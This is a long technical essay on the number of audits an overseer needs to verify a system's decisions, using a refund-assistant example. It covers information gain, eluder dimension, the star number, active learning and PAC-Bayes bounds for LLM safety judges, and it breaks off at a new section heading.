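*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) examines how many observations it takes to confirm or reject a hypothesis. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a string of symbols that an observer compares with the true string, one position at a time. The observer can reject the hypothesis after one mismatch, but must find a match at every position to confirm it with certainty. The refund assistant's behaviour can be written as such a string, with one decision for each of the 1,024 combinations of facts.

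Binary search is only an apparent exception to this. It confirms one threshold out of 1,024 after ten queries by rejecting the other 1,023, and this works only if the true function is certain to be in the class.

The number of observations needed for a rejection depends on how much the hypothesis gets wrong. Prijatelj and colleagues work out the case where two strings of length L differ in K places and the observer compares positions in random order. The chance of having found a difference after i comparisons is

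1 − C(L − K, i) / C(L, i),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a single difference this is simply i/L. If the assistant departs from the correct policy on one combination out of 1,024, then 100 random comparisons have a 10% chance of revealing it. If it departs on ten, the chance is 64%.

When a system's behaviour is partly random, no finite number of observations can confirm a hypothesis about it with certainty, so the overseer can only raise the hypothesis's probability to some chosen level p. By Bayes' rule, raising it from a starting value π takes log₂(p/π) bits of evidence in its favour, so going from 1/1,024 to 95% takes 9.9 bits. Prijatelj and colleagues use this approach to derive an expected number of observations. This number depends on the starting probabilities and on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ, whereas standard bounds use only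 the number of hypotheses. The unknown number of observations appears on both sides of their formula, so the formula does not give it directly.

Updating probabilities by Bayes' rule will not show an observer that every hypothesis in the class is wrong, because the probabilities converge on the best available hypothesis even if none is true. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore add a separate test of whether the observations are about as probable as the favoured hypothesis implies. If they are much more or less probable, the observer should reject even that hypothesis.

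In the hidden-exception class, two errors are enough to reject all 1,024 functions, because each function allows only one. But an overseer who follows the information-gain rule will stop at the first error, because only one function then remains and further queries have zero expected information gain.

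## Information gain for systems with continuous outputs

Many systems return numbers instead of yes or no. Suppose the retailer's assistant now sets the amount of each refund, and let f(x) be its overpayment on claim x, which is negative if it pays too little. There are infinitely many possible functions f, so the overseer can't list them and rule them out one by one. Each audit also contains random error, because two careful auditors would rarely value a damaged kettle at the same sum. If the overseer has a probability distribution over the functions, they can still measure how much an audit reveals.

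The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the values of f as normally distributed unknowns, correlated across inputs. The *kernel* k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) before any query. Auditing one claim reveals a good deal about another if their covariance is large, and nothing if it is zero. The kernel determines which functions are plausible, so it replaces the hypothesis class.

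After n audits with error variance σ², the value at any input x is still normally distributed, with variance

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

Here K is the table of kernel values between the n queried inputs, kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each queried input, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is the uncertainty the audits have removed.

The information gain also has an exact formula. The entropy of n jointly normal quantities is half the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix, plus a constant. The answers have covariance K + σ²I, but if f were known only the auditors' errors would remain, with covariance σ²I. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives ½ log det(I + K/σ²). The *maximum information gain* is the largest value this can take for any n inputs:

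γ_n = max ½ log det(I + K/σ²).

Some papers omit the ½, which doubles every value. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The determinant accounts for overlap between queries. Suppose every input has prior variance 1 under the kernel, and the auditors' errors also have variance 1. A hundred audits of unrelated claims yield 34.7 nats, while a hundred audits of the same claim yield 2.3.

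### From information gain to a number of queries

If k(x, x) is never more than 1, no value starts with a variance above 1. A query at an input with current variance v adds ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) to the information gain. Because the logarithm is concave, this is at least v times ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) whenever v is between 0 and 1. The sum of the variances at the queried inputs, each taken just before its query, is therefore at most Cγ_n, where C = 2/ln(1 + 1/σ²).

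Now let the overseer always query the input with the largest current variance. Each term in that sum is then the largest variance anywhere at the time. Further answers never raise a variance, so the largest one left at the end can't exceed any of the n terms, or their average. Therefore

v(x) ≤ Cγ_n / n for every input x.

The overseer can stop once the right-hand side falls below the square of the standard deviation they will tolerate.

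This guarantee covers every input, but it depends on the model. If the standard deviation is £1, the true overpayment on any given claim has a 95% chance of being within about £2 of the estimate. Covering every claim at once requires a wider margin. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) derive such a margin in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* by assuming a limit on f's complexity, measured by a norm that the kernel defines, rather than treating f as random. The higher the limit, the wider the margin. The overseer has to supply this limit because no finite set of answers can establish it.

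v(x) depends on the queried inputs but not on the answers. The overseer can therefore list all the queries before the first audit and divide them among many auditors, which is impossible with binary search. Fixing the list in advance also makes the queried inputs independent of the errors in the answers, a condition for the confidence interval that Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022) prove in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*.

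The drawback is that a surprising answer doesn't raise the variance. If an audit finds an overpayment of £500 where the model expected about £10, the estimate changes but the calculated uncertainty shrinks exactly as planned. The stopping rule can't detect a badly chosen kernel, so the overseer needs a separate test of the model, like the one Prijatelj and colleagues add to Bayesian updating.

### A worked example with linear functions

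Suppose the overpayment is a weighted sum of d features of the claim, and the overseer doesn't know the weights. We measure money in units of £10 and scale the features so that the overpayment on any claim starts with a standard deviation of at most one unit. The auditors' error also has a standard deviation of one unit. The overseer wants to predict the overpayment on every claim with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, or £1.

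The information gain is greatest when the queries are spread evenly over the d directions, so γ_n is at most (d/2) ln(1 + n/d). With C = 2/ln 2, the variance bound becomes

d log₂(1 + n/d) / n ≤ 0.01,

which holds once n reaches about 996d. That is about 10,000 audits for ten features and about 1 million for 1,000 features.

In this simple case, the exact number can be calculated. Auditing m claims that each isolate the same feature reduces the variance in that direction from 1 to 1/(1 + m), so reaching 0.01 takes 99 audits. Doing this for all d features takes 99d audits, and no other choice of queries needs fewer. Ten features need 990 audits, which would take the retailer five months, and 1,000 features need 99,000, which would take 41 years. The general bound is about ten times too high here, but it correctly shows that n grows in proportion to d.

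The factor of 99 comes from averaging out the auditors' errors, and the factor of d comes from how expressive the class is. If the auditors made no errors, d well-chosen audits would determine the function exactly.

### Rougher functions need far more queries

Other kernels allow functions that bend. The squared-exponential kernel, whose correlations fall with distance along a bell curve, favours very smooth functions. Neural networks have kernels too. When a very wide network trains from random starting weights, each weight barely moves, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights. In the limit of infinite width, training is equivalent to prediction with a kernel called the *neural tangent kernel*, whose smoothness depends on the network's units. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

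The table gives growth rates for inputs with d features. It omits constants throughout and logarithmic factors in every row except the second. The rates for network kernels come from Vakili and colleagues and assume that inputs lie on a sphere.

| Kernel | Growth of γ_n | Queries for standard deviation ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | d ln n | d/ε² |
| Squared-exponential | (ln n)^(d+1) | (1/ε²) × (ln(1/ε))^(d+1) |
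| Network of ReLU units | n^((d−1)/d) | (1/ε)^(2d) |
| Network of squared ReLU units | n^((d−1)/(d+2)) | (1/ε)^((2d+4)/3) |

For the ReLU network with ε = 0.1, each extra feature multiplies the number of queries by 100, so ten features require about 10²⁰ queries. Squaring the output of each unit makes the functions smoother and reduces the total for ten features to about 10⁸. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ_n grows slowly with n, but many features are still a problem because the exponent d + 1 increases with the number of features.

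Vakili and colleagues show that the kernel of a ReLU network with at least two hidden layers allows the same functions as the Laplace kernel, a standard model of rough functions. Under that kernel, the variance at an input grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the nearest well-measured input. To keep the variance below ε², the overseer needs a well-measured input within about ε² of every other input. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes about (1/ε²)^(d−1) neighbourhoods. Each requires about 1/ε² audits to average out the auditors' errors, and multiplying the two gives the ReLU figure of (1/ε)^(2d).

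In experiments with two to four features and up to 8,192 data points, Vakili and colleagues found that the error of trained models fell at rates consistent with their theory, and fell more slowly when there were more features. Salgia and colleagues proved that finite networks stay close to the kernel's predictions if they are wide enough. But practical networks often change their internal features substantially during training, and the theory doesn't cover those that do. The rates for γ_n are upper bounds, so they don't by themselves prove that an overseer needs that many queries.

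### Surprises that never run out

The *eluder dimension*, a different measure of expressiveness, leads to a lower bound. Suppose the overseer has already queried some inputs. Two functions in the class nearly agree on those inputs if their squared differences there sum to at most ε². The earlier answers settle a new input at scale ε if every such pair also agrees to within ε at that input. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, at some scale of ε or larger, no input is settled by the ones before it. Each answer in such a sequence could still surprise an overseer who knows all the earlier ones.

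The eluder dimension allows for the worst possible order of inputs. If the right rule is to approve claims up to a threshold in whole pounds, with a maximum of £1,000, an overseer who audits claims of £1, £2, £3 and so on may find that each should be approved without learning whether the next one should be. The eluder dimension is therefore 1,000, although binary search finds the threshold in ten queries. The eluder dimension is a better guide for an overseer who has to take claims as they arrive than for one who can choose them.

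For kernel classes, eluder dimension and information gain are closely linked. *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (Huang, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) defines the *critical information gain* as the smallest number of queries k at which the maximum information gain is at most a fixed constant times k. Up to that point, each query can still add substantial information on average, but later queries start to repeat what earlier ones revealed.

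Their proof compares surprise with information one query at a time. Using the version of information gain without the ½, and setting the noise variance according to ε, they show that an input that can still surprise the overseer must add more than ln(3/2) to the information gain, and that any input that adds more than ln 2 can still surprise the overseer. A long sequence of surprises therefore requires a large information gain, and vice versa, with the two measures matching up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

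The first half of this result implies that, for linear functions of ten features with the weight and feature vectors each scaled to a length of at most 1, fewer than 225 inputs in a row can produce surprises of more than 0.1. With 1,000 features the limit is about 22,500, so it too grows in proportion to d.

A single ReLU unit behaves very differently. It has only one more parameter than a linear function, but Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, proved that its eluder dimension is at least

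(R/4ε)^(d/2),

where R limits the size of the weights. With R = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 3,125 for ten features, nearly 10 million for twenty and about 10³⁵ for a hundred.

The proof constructs a hidden-exception class from many points on a sphere, no two of them too close together. Each point has a ReLU unit that outputs ε at that point and zero at all the others, because its cut-off is so high that only inputs in almost exactly that point's direction activate it. The safe baseline is zero everywhere. An overseer who can query only these points has to check every one to rule out an exception, and the number of such points that fit on a sphere grows exponentially with its dimension.

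The eluder dimension can also be low for rules that are far from linear in the ordinary sense, such as the parity rules that Li and colleagues consider. A parity rule might approve a claim if an even number of some unknown subset of ten facts hold. There are 1,024 such rules, but each surprising answer gives a new equation for the unknown subset, so there can be at most ten surprises.

### How expressive a trained network is in effect

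The ReLU unit shows that a class with few parameters can need many queries. The opposite also happens, because many parameters of a large network may have little effect on what it computes. Researchers have tried to measure this by finding how short a description of a trained network can be.

A short description reduces the number of checks because of a refinement of the union bound. The ordinary version shares the failure probability δ equally among all M functions. The overseer can instead fix a code before seeing any data and give a function that takes L bits to describe a share of 2^(−L) times δ. If no codeword is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. A function that passes n clean checks then has an error rate below ε, at confidence 1 − δ, provided that

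n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The bound now depends on the length of the chosen function's description, not on the size of the whole class. *PAC-Bayes bounds* extend this reasoning to probability distributions over functions and also allow for errors in the checks. When the description is too long for the amount of data, the bound is *vacuous*, meaning it shows only that the error rate is at most 100%.

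Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied such bounds to models that judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. They fine-tuned existing judges with up to 8 billion parameters on new safety data. The original judge is fixed before the new data arrive, so only the change has to be described. In their most compact method, training adjusts as little as one number per layer, which they round to two bits. For a judge with 32 layers, describing the change takes 64 bits, plus 16 for a shared scale.

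On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, their best certificate shows with 95% confidence that the judge errs on at most 16.9% of cases, and its measured error on test data was 16.2%. With only 792 examples from another dataset, the certified bound for the same base model is 36.0%, and the measured error is 15.8%. The researchers also tried LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, whose changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Its bounds were vacuous in every case. On the large dataset, however, it produced a more accurate version of the same judge, with an error rate of 14.1%, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a system is worse.

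An overseer who can get fresh labels can use a simpler method, which is to test the judge on examples that played no part in training. If the more accurate judge made 14.1% errors on 10,000 such examples, a standard inequality would put its true error rate below about 15.3%, whatever its description length. Lamb and colleagues found that on their two smallest datasets, setting aside about a tenth of the data for testing was enough to match the compression bounds. Those bounds are most useful when labels are so scarce that the same examples must be used for both training and certification. They cover only average error, and they no longer hold if the chatbot, its instructions or the mix of prompts changes.

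*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning, describing only the change from the pre-trained model. A small change can be enough to adapt a model. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding that adjusting 200 parameters brought a language model with 335 million to within 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. But a short description of the change doesn't mean that the underlying model is simple.

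Describing an entire language model takes far more bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a student model generates its own training text and a teacher model, trained on real data, selects the samples the student learns from. The description of the student records only these selections, which take few bits when the two models make nearly the same predictions. For models of up to about a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the description was around one bit per parameter. The number of bits per parameter fell as models grew, and larger models needed fewer bits in total to reach the same accuracy.

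These descriptions gave the best bounds so far on how well such models predict new text. They work because training supplies billions of tokens, which an auditor can't match. At one bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model would need about 69 billion clean checks to establish a 1% error rate by the formula above. The guarantee also covers only average prediction of text from the same source, not whether the model acts safely. It applies to the student, so an overseer who deploys the teacher can't rely on it. Earlier bounds often had a similar gap. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), most covered compressed or randomised networks instead of the network as trained.

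A second line of research measures how much freedom the data leave to a network's parameters. Training minimises a quantity called the loss. The region of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of its minimum has a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε falls, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. With two parameters a and b and a loss of a² + b², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just a², then b can take any value and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In general, λ is d/2 when the data determine all d parameters, and lower when they leave some free.

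Urdshals and colleagues proved that λ replaces d/2 in a classical formula for description length. If the model can represent the true source of the data, some code describes n data points with about λ log n more than the ideal length. They then compared estimates of λ with the compressibility of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress, and for compression by rounding the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer such as Pythia, so this comparison checks the estimates only indirectly.

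Researchers also haven't settled how much λ adds to simpler measures. Urdshals and colleagues argue that free directions matter more to compressibility than curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that near a trained network any estimate of λ is a function of this curvature plus corrections, so researchers need to compute both the estimate and the curvature to find out whether λ adds anything.

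For an overseer, the larger difficulty is that λ depends on the training data. A direction counts as free if moving along it leaves the loss on those data unchanged, but the move may still change how the system behaves on other inputs. Short descriptions have the same weakness when the overseer wants a guarantee that covers every input. Identifying a hidden exception took up to 1,023 queries in a class of only 10 bits. It could take about 10²⁴ queries in a hidden-exception class of 80 bits, which is the size of the change to the 32-layer safety judge.

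## When choosing the queries reduces their number

Ten well-chosen queries can tell 1,024 thresholds apart, but no way of choosing queries greatly reduces the number needed for a hidden-exception class. Learning theorists have looked for measures that predict how much choosing the queries helps an overseer.

Choosing the queries greatly reduces the number needed to learn a threshold. Each refund claim can be given a position between 0 and 1, equal to the share of claims for smaller amounts. The retailer already has every amount on file, so it needs audits only to find the right decisions. If the right rule is to reject claims at or above some threshold, ten steps of binary search narrow the threshold's position to an interval that holds 1/1,024 of all claims. Any threshold in that interval errs on less than 0.1% of all claims, so ten audits are enough for ε = 0.001.

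Suppose instead that the auditor draws claims at random and places the threshold at the smallest claim found to deserve rejection. This errs on more than 0.1% of claims only if no audit fell in the 0.1% just above the true threshold. After n audits, the chance of that is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at 2,995 audits. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) states the general result that, for an error tolerance of ε, binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε) queries and random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds three or four audits to the binary search but requires ten times as many random audits.

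The same ten audits can replace the 2,995 clean random audits needed to show that a finished system errs on less than 0.1% of claims. Once the retailer knows the right rule to within 0.1%, it can compare that rule with the assistant's recorded decisions on all 20,000 claims without further audits. The assistant's true error rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the share of claims on which the rule and the recorded decisions differ. This works only if the right rule is a threshold, while random audits of a finished system work without that assumption.

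The retailer doesn't need to know how amounts are distributed. It can draw 2,995 claims at random, sort them by amount and search for the point where the right decision switches from approval to rejection. There are 2,996 possible places for the switch, so twelve audits are enough to determine the right decision on all 2,995 claims. Choosing which inputs to query from a large stock whose answers are hidden is called *pool-based* active learning.

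### A short band can hide anywhere

Suppose instead that the right rule rejects only claims whose amounts fall within a certain band. The VC dimension rises only from 1 to 2, but most of the advantage of choosing the queries disappears. Even if every audit so far has found approval correct, a band could still lie between two neighbouring audited claims. To rule out a band that holds more than 0.1% of claims, the auditor has to check at least one claim in every stretch of that size, which takes about a thousand audits.

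Random audits don't do much worse than chosen ones. An auditor who adopts the narrowest band that covers every claim found to deserve rejection can err only by missing claims at the two ends of the true band. The chance of missing more than 0.1% of all claims equals the chance that at most one of n random audits lands in a given 0.1% of claims. This chance falls to 5% at about 4,740 audits. Choosing the queries therefore reduces the number of audits by a factor of about five instead of 300, and the number needed grows as 1/ε with either method.

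As with Dasgupta's arcs on a circle, nearly all of this effort goes into finding the band. If the band holds at least 10% of claims, nine evenly spaced audits are sure to hit it, and eight more at each end locate its edges closely enough, for a total of 25. If a customer complaint has already revealed one claim inside the band, two binary searches from that claim find both edges in at most 22 audits, however narrow the band is.

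### Querying only where the remaining rules disagree

Binary search needs the claims to have a natural order. A more general method keeps track of the rules that fit all the answers so far. The *region of disagreement* of a set of rules V, written DIS(V), is the set of inputs on which at least two rules in V give different answers. In the earlier example of a threshold between £60 and £100, this region is the range between those amounts. A query outside the region can't rule out any of the remaining rules.

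Cohn, Atlas and Ladner turned this into an algorithm in 1994, now known by their initials as CAL:

1. Draw an input at random, without its answer.
2. Search for a rule that fits all the recorded answers and says yes on the new input, and for another that fits them all and says no.
3. If both exist, query the input and record the answer. If only one exists, record its answer without a query.
4. Repeat until N inputs have recorded answers, then return any rule that fits them all.

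If the true rule is in the class, it fits every answer, so it is always among the remaining rules. When those rules all agree on an input, the answer that CAL fills in without a query is therefore correct. The result is the same as if the overseer had queried all N inputs, so the guarantee for N random queries still applies.

Step 2 requires a way to show that no rule fits the answers. A standard optimisation method does this for linear rules. For large neural networks, failing to train one that fits the answers doesn't prove that none exists.

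The number of queries depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Let B(f\*, r) be the set of rules that differ from the true rule f\* on at most a share r of inputs. The *disagreement coefficient*, in the form that *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses, is

θ = the largest value, over all r > ε, of P(x is in DIS(B(f\*, r))) / r.

The disagreement coefficient, θ, is the share of claims still in doubt divided by r, the highest error rate allowed among the remaining rules, at whichever r above ε makes this ratio largest. A threshold that errs on at most a share r of claims lies within r of the true one on either side, so 2r of the claims are in doubt and θ = 2. For a band that holds a share w of claims, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w. While r is smaller than w, each of the band's two edges can move by r in either direction, which puts 4r of the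 claims in doubt. Once r reaches w, a rule can drop the true band and put a tiny one anywhere else, so every claim is in doubt. If there is no band and ε = 0.001, θ is 1,000.

The bound on queries follows in a few steps. By the VC bound, after t inputs every remaining rule has an error rate of at most about (d ln t + ln(1/δ))/t, where d is the VC dimension. The next input falls in the region of disagreement with probability at most θ times that. Adding these probabilities up over N inputs turns the 1/t into ln N, so CAL makes at most about

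θ · (d ln N + ln(1/δ)) · ln N

queries, leaving out a constant. N itself is of order 1/ε, up to the usual factors of d and logarithms. If θ stays bounded as ε shrinks, the number of queries grows only with powers of ln(1/ε).

For thresholds, a direct calculation shows that CAL audits at most about 16 of the 2,995 claims on average. Binary search needs only 12 audits because it picks the best input in the region, whereas CAL accepts any input there. If the right rule has no band, CAL audits every claim it draws, because a tiny band could surround any amount it hasn't yet audited.

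### The star number

The disagreement coefficient depends on the distribution of inputs and on the true rule, which the overseer doesn't know in advance. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines a worst-case measure that depends only on the class, called the *star number* s. It is the largest number of inputs x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a base function f₀ and variants f₁, …, f_s such that, among these inputs, each fᵢ differs from f₀ only at xᵢ. If there is no largest number, s is infinite.

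In a hidden-exception class, each variant differs from the base function on exactly one input. The star number requires this only within a chosen set of inputs, and a variant may differ on any number of inputs outside it. The star number can therefore be used to find hidden exceptions in classes that look quite different, such as rules that reject a band of claim amounts. For any number of claims with different amounts, the base function can approve them all, and each variant can reject a band so narrow that it contains only one of them. The star number of bands is therefore infinite. The same construction works for linear rules on two or more features and for rules that reject a rectangular region.

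Thresholds have star number 2. With one claim on each side, the threshold can move past either claim without passing the other. With three claims, two must be on the same side, and the threshold can't move past the farther one without also passing the nearer. Hanneke and Yang also worked out an intermediate case, in which the band spans at least a fraction w of the range. The star number is then about 2/w, or about 20 when w is a tenth.

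A large star number can force the overseer to make many queries. Suppose the class has a star set of just under 1/ε inputs, and that only these inputs occur, all equally often. If the base function is the true one, the overseer has to query nearly all of them, as with hidden exceptions, because a variant that differs from the base function on just one input has an error rate above ε.

CAL needs few queries when the star number s is small. Take t random inputs and mark each one whose right answer isn't settled by the right answers to the other t − 1. For every marked input, some rule agrees with the true rule on all the others but not on that one, so the marked inputs form a star set and there are at most s of them. Because the inputs are in random order, the last one is marked with probability at most s/t. CAL queries the last input exactly when it is marked. Summing these probabilities from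 t = 1 to N shows that CAL makes at most s(1 + ln N) queries on average over N inputs, whatever their distribution.

Hanneke and Yang's full result for correct answers, again leaving out constants, is that the worst-case number of queries lies between

max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, ln min(1/ε, M) } and min{ s, d/ε, sd/ln s } · ln(1/ε),

where M is the number of functions in the class. It holds for ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3. If s is finite, the count grows only as ln(1/ε). If s is infinite, it grows at least as fast as 1/ε, which is also the rate for random queries. Neither limit contains δ, so greater confidence costs almost nothing when answers are reliable and unqueried inputs are free.

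The VC dimension can't serve this purpose. It never exceeds the star number, because a set of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible is also a star set. But a class can have VC dimension 1 and an infinite star number. One example is the class of rules with one hidden exception among infinitely many inputs. Hanneke and Yang proved that the largest value of the disagreement coefficient over all distributions and true rules equals the star number, and that the same is true of almost every other measure that researchers had proposed for active learning.

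Two classes with the same star number s and VC dimension d can need different numbers of queries. One class allows up to d exceptions anywhere among infinitely many inputs. Another allows any pattern on d particular inputs or a single exception elsewhere. Both have VC dimension d and an infinite star number, but up to logarithmic factors, the first needs about d/ε queries and the second needs only the larger of d and 1/ε.

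The worst case can also overstate how many queries are needed. Linear rules have an infinite star number, but if they have no cut-off and the feature vectors point evenly in all directions, θ is at most π√d and CAL needs few queries. Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that, for any class of finite VC dimension with correct answers, any passive method can be converted into an active one that needs fewer answers once ε is small enough, for every true rule and distribution except trivial ones. This is possible for bands because the number of queries needed to find a particular band doesn't rise as ε shrinks, and binary search can then locate its edges.

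This helps an overseer less than it seems to, because Hanneke's result concerns the number of answers needed before the learned rule is accurate, and the overseer can need far more before relying on it. For example, if the right rule has no band, an auditor who guesses that there is none is correct before the first audit, but confirming the guess to within 0.1% still takes about a thousand audits.

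### How the measures fit together

The eluder dimension allows for the worst order of inputs, so it can be much larger than the star number. Li and colleagues explain the difference for yes/no rules with a third measure. The *threshold dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of inputs for which the class has a base function and, for each position in the sequence, a variant that agrees with the base function before that position and disagrees with it from there on. If this length is T, their theorem says that

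max(s, T) ≤ eluder dimension ≤ 4^max(s, T).

The eluder dimension is therefore finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. Thresholds over n different amounts have star number 2 but eluder dimension n, and the difference is due to their threshold dimension.

Each input in an eluder sequence has a variant that agrees with the base function on all earlier inputs and disagrees on that one. The variant may agree or disagree with it on later inputs. The proof colours a pair of inputs red if the earlier input's variant disagrees with the base function on the later input, and blue if it agrees. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that any 4ᵏ inputs include k whose pairs all have the same colour. These k inputs form a star set if the pairs are all blue and a threshold sequence if they are all red.

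Hanneke (2024) later found a simpler condition in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*. A class of yes/no functions has a finite eluder dimension exactly when the class is finite. For a class of M functions, the dimension is at least log₂ M and at most M − 1. The 1,024 parity rules on ten facts have the minimum, 10, and thresholds have the maximum. An infinite class can have a finite eluder dimension only in the version for numerical outputs, which ignores differences smaller than some tolerance.

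Hanneke also proved a bound linking the star number s to the *Littlestone dimension* L, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible online learner. For a class of M yes/no functions, s × L is at least log₂ M, and in an infinite class at least one of the two is infinite. With 1,024 thresholds, s is 2 but L is 10. With hidden exceptions, s is about as large as the class but L is 1, because a learner that predicts safe behaviour errs once and then knows the exception. If the class is very large, an overseer can't expect both to identify the rule with a few chosen queries and to see few mistakes from a system that learns on the job.

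### When the right rule is outside the class

All the counts so far assume that the answers are correct and that the true rule is in the class. If the true rule is outside the class, an overseer who chooses the queries may never audit the claims that would reveal this, like the earlier auditor who assumed a threshold when the right rule was a band. If the right rule rejects only a band containing the middle 1% of claims, binary search ends with a threshold at the band's lower edge, which wrongly rejects 49.5% of all claims. A threshold that approves everything would be wrong on only 1%.

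CAL has the same weakness. It fills in answers that agree with some rule in the class and queries only where the remaining rules allow both answers, so a contradiction never arises. A few random audits can guard against this. If the error rate is 49.5%, six audits have a 98% chance of finding at least one error.

*Agnostic* active learning allows for the possibility that every rule in the class makes errors. It aims for an error rate within ε of ν, the error rate of the best rule. An agnostic algorithm can't discard a rule after one wrong answer, because the best rule can also get some inputs wrong. It has to wait until one rule is clearly worse than another, and the 1/ε² in the number of queries comes from this comparison.

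Suppose one rule errs on 5% of claims and another on 5.1%, and they give different decisions on 10% of claims. Only those disputed claims help an auditor tell which rule is better, and the better rule is right on 50.5% of them. The uncertainty in a share measured from n answers shrinks as 1/√n, so telling 50.5% from 49.5% takes on the order of 10,000 answers. An auditor who chooses only disputed claims needs about that many, while one who draws from all claims needs about 100,000, because only one in ten is disputed.

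More generally, if two rules disagree on a share ρ of inputs, chosen queries need about ρ²/ε² answers and random ones about ρ/ε². Rules whose error rates are close to ν can disagree on at most about 2ν of inputs. This accounts for the dν²/ε² that Hanneke and Yang give as a minimum for chosen queries, and for the d(ν + ε)/ε² that *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) gives for random ones. Choosing the queries therefore leaves the 1/ε² in place but saves a factor of about 1/ν, which is 20 if the best rule errs on 5% of inputs and only 3 if it errs on a third.

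For a long time researchers didn't know whether every class allowed this saving. The query counts of earlier general algorithms included an additional factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, which could cancel the whole saving for classes with an infinite star number. Hanneke and Yang removed this factor for the case where the best possible rule belongs to the class and only the answers are noisy, but they didn't resolve the agnostic case. Hanneke (2025) resolved it in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, with an algorithm whose query count has a leading term that is always smaller than the passive count, by a factor proportional to ν. The remaining terms still matter when ν is small, because the agnostic setting includes the case ν = 0, where the minimum of s and 1/ε applies.

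These results describe the worst case for a class. For a finite class of M rules and a particular distribution, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* gives a method that needs at most about ln M times as many queries as the best possible method. This bound is a counterpart of Dasgupta's guarantee for greedy choice that applies to imperfect rules. The paper also proves that improving on this factor in general is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to do so.

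### When the answers are noisy

The number of extra audits that noise requires depends on where the noise occurs. If each audit is wrong with the same probability β, independently of the others, the retailer can repeat each audit and take the majority result. With β = 0.1, seven audits of the same claim give a wrong majority 0.27% of the time. A ten-step binary search then takes 70 audits and goes wrong less than 3% of the time. The number of repeats grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2β)², and with β = 0.4 it is about 160 per claim.

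Hanneke and Yang's algorithm divides the inputs into small groups where the right answer is nearly always the same. It queries several inputs from each group instead of repeating an audit, because repetition doesn't help if it would produce the same mistake again.

Noise requires more answers when it is concentrated on close calls, where even good auditors split almost evenly. Suppose the share of claims whose majority answer has a probability within γ of one half is proportional to γ. Passive learning then needs about 1/ε^1.5 answers and active learning about 1/ε. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 32,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor of d. Hanneke and Yang found that at this level of noise or above, the star number hardly matters. Settling the close calls takes so many queries that searching for short bands adds little to the total, and all classes with the same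 VC dimension need about the same number.

The overseer can avoid many of these queries by letting the learned rule abstain. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), abstaining is penalized slightly less than a random guess, so the algorithm need not determine which answer is more likely when the two are almost equally likely. This brings the number of queries back to a power of ln(1/ε) for suitable classes, without any limit on the noise. The algorithm abstains only where the answers are close to random, and it avoids the common fault of using most of its queries on the noisiest inputs. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, extends the method to neural networks. The retailer would still need someone to decide the claims on which the rule abstains.

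The table gives the number of audits for ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence when every answer is correct and the true rule is in the class. The first three rows use the positions defined above, and the last two use the worst-case distribution of inputs. The figures for linear rules are growth rates that omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Random audits | Chosen audits |
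| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2,995 | 10 |
| Bands holding at least 10% of claims | 2 | about 20 | about 4,740 | 25 |
| Bands of any width | 2 | infinite | about 4,740 | about 1,000 |
| Hidden exceptions among M inputs, with M over 1,000 | 1 | M | 2,995 | about 1,000 |
| Linear rules on k features, with k at least 2 | k + 1 | infinite | k/ε | k/ε |

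## Systems that must know when to ask

An overseer who certifies a system decides once whether to trust it. A system in use could make a similar decision for every input, answering when earlier evidence settles the answer and asking a person when it doesn't. The retailer's assistant would decide most claims itself and send the auditor only the ones it can't settle. The number it has to send depends mainly on whether it is allowed to make any mistakes.

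### One learner that may err and one that may not

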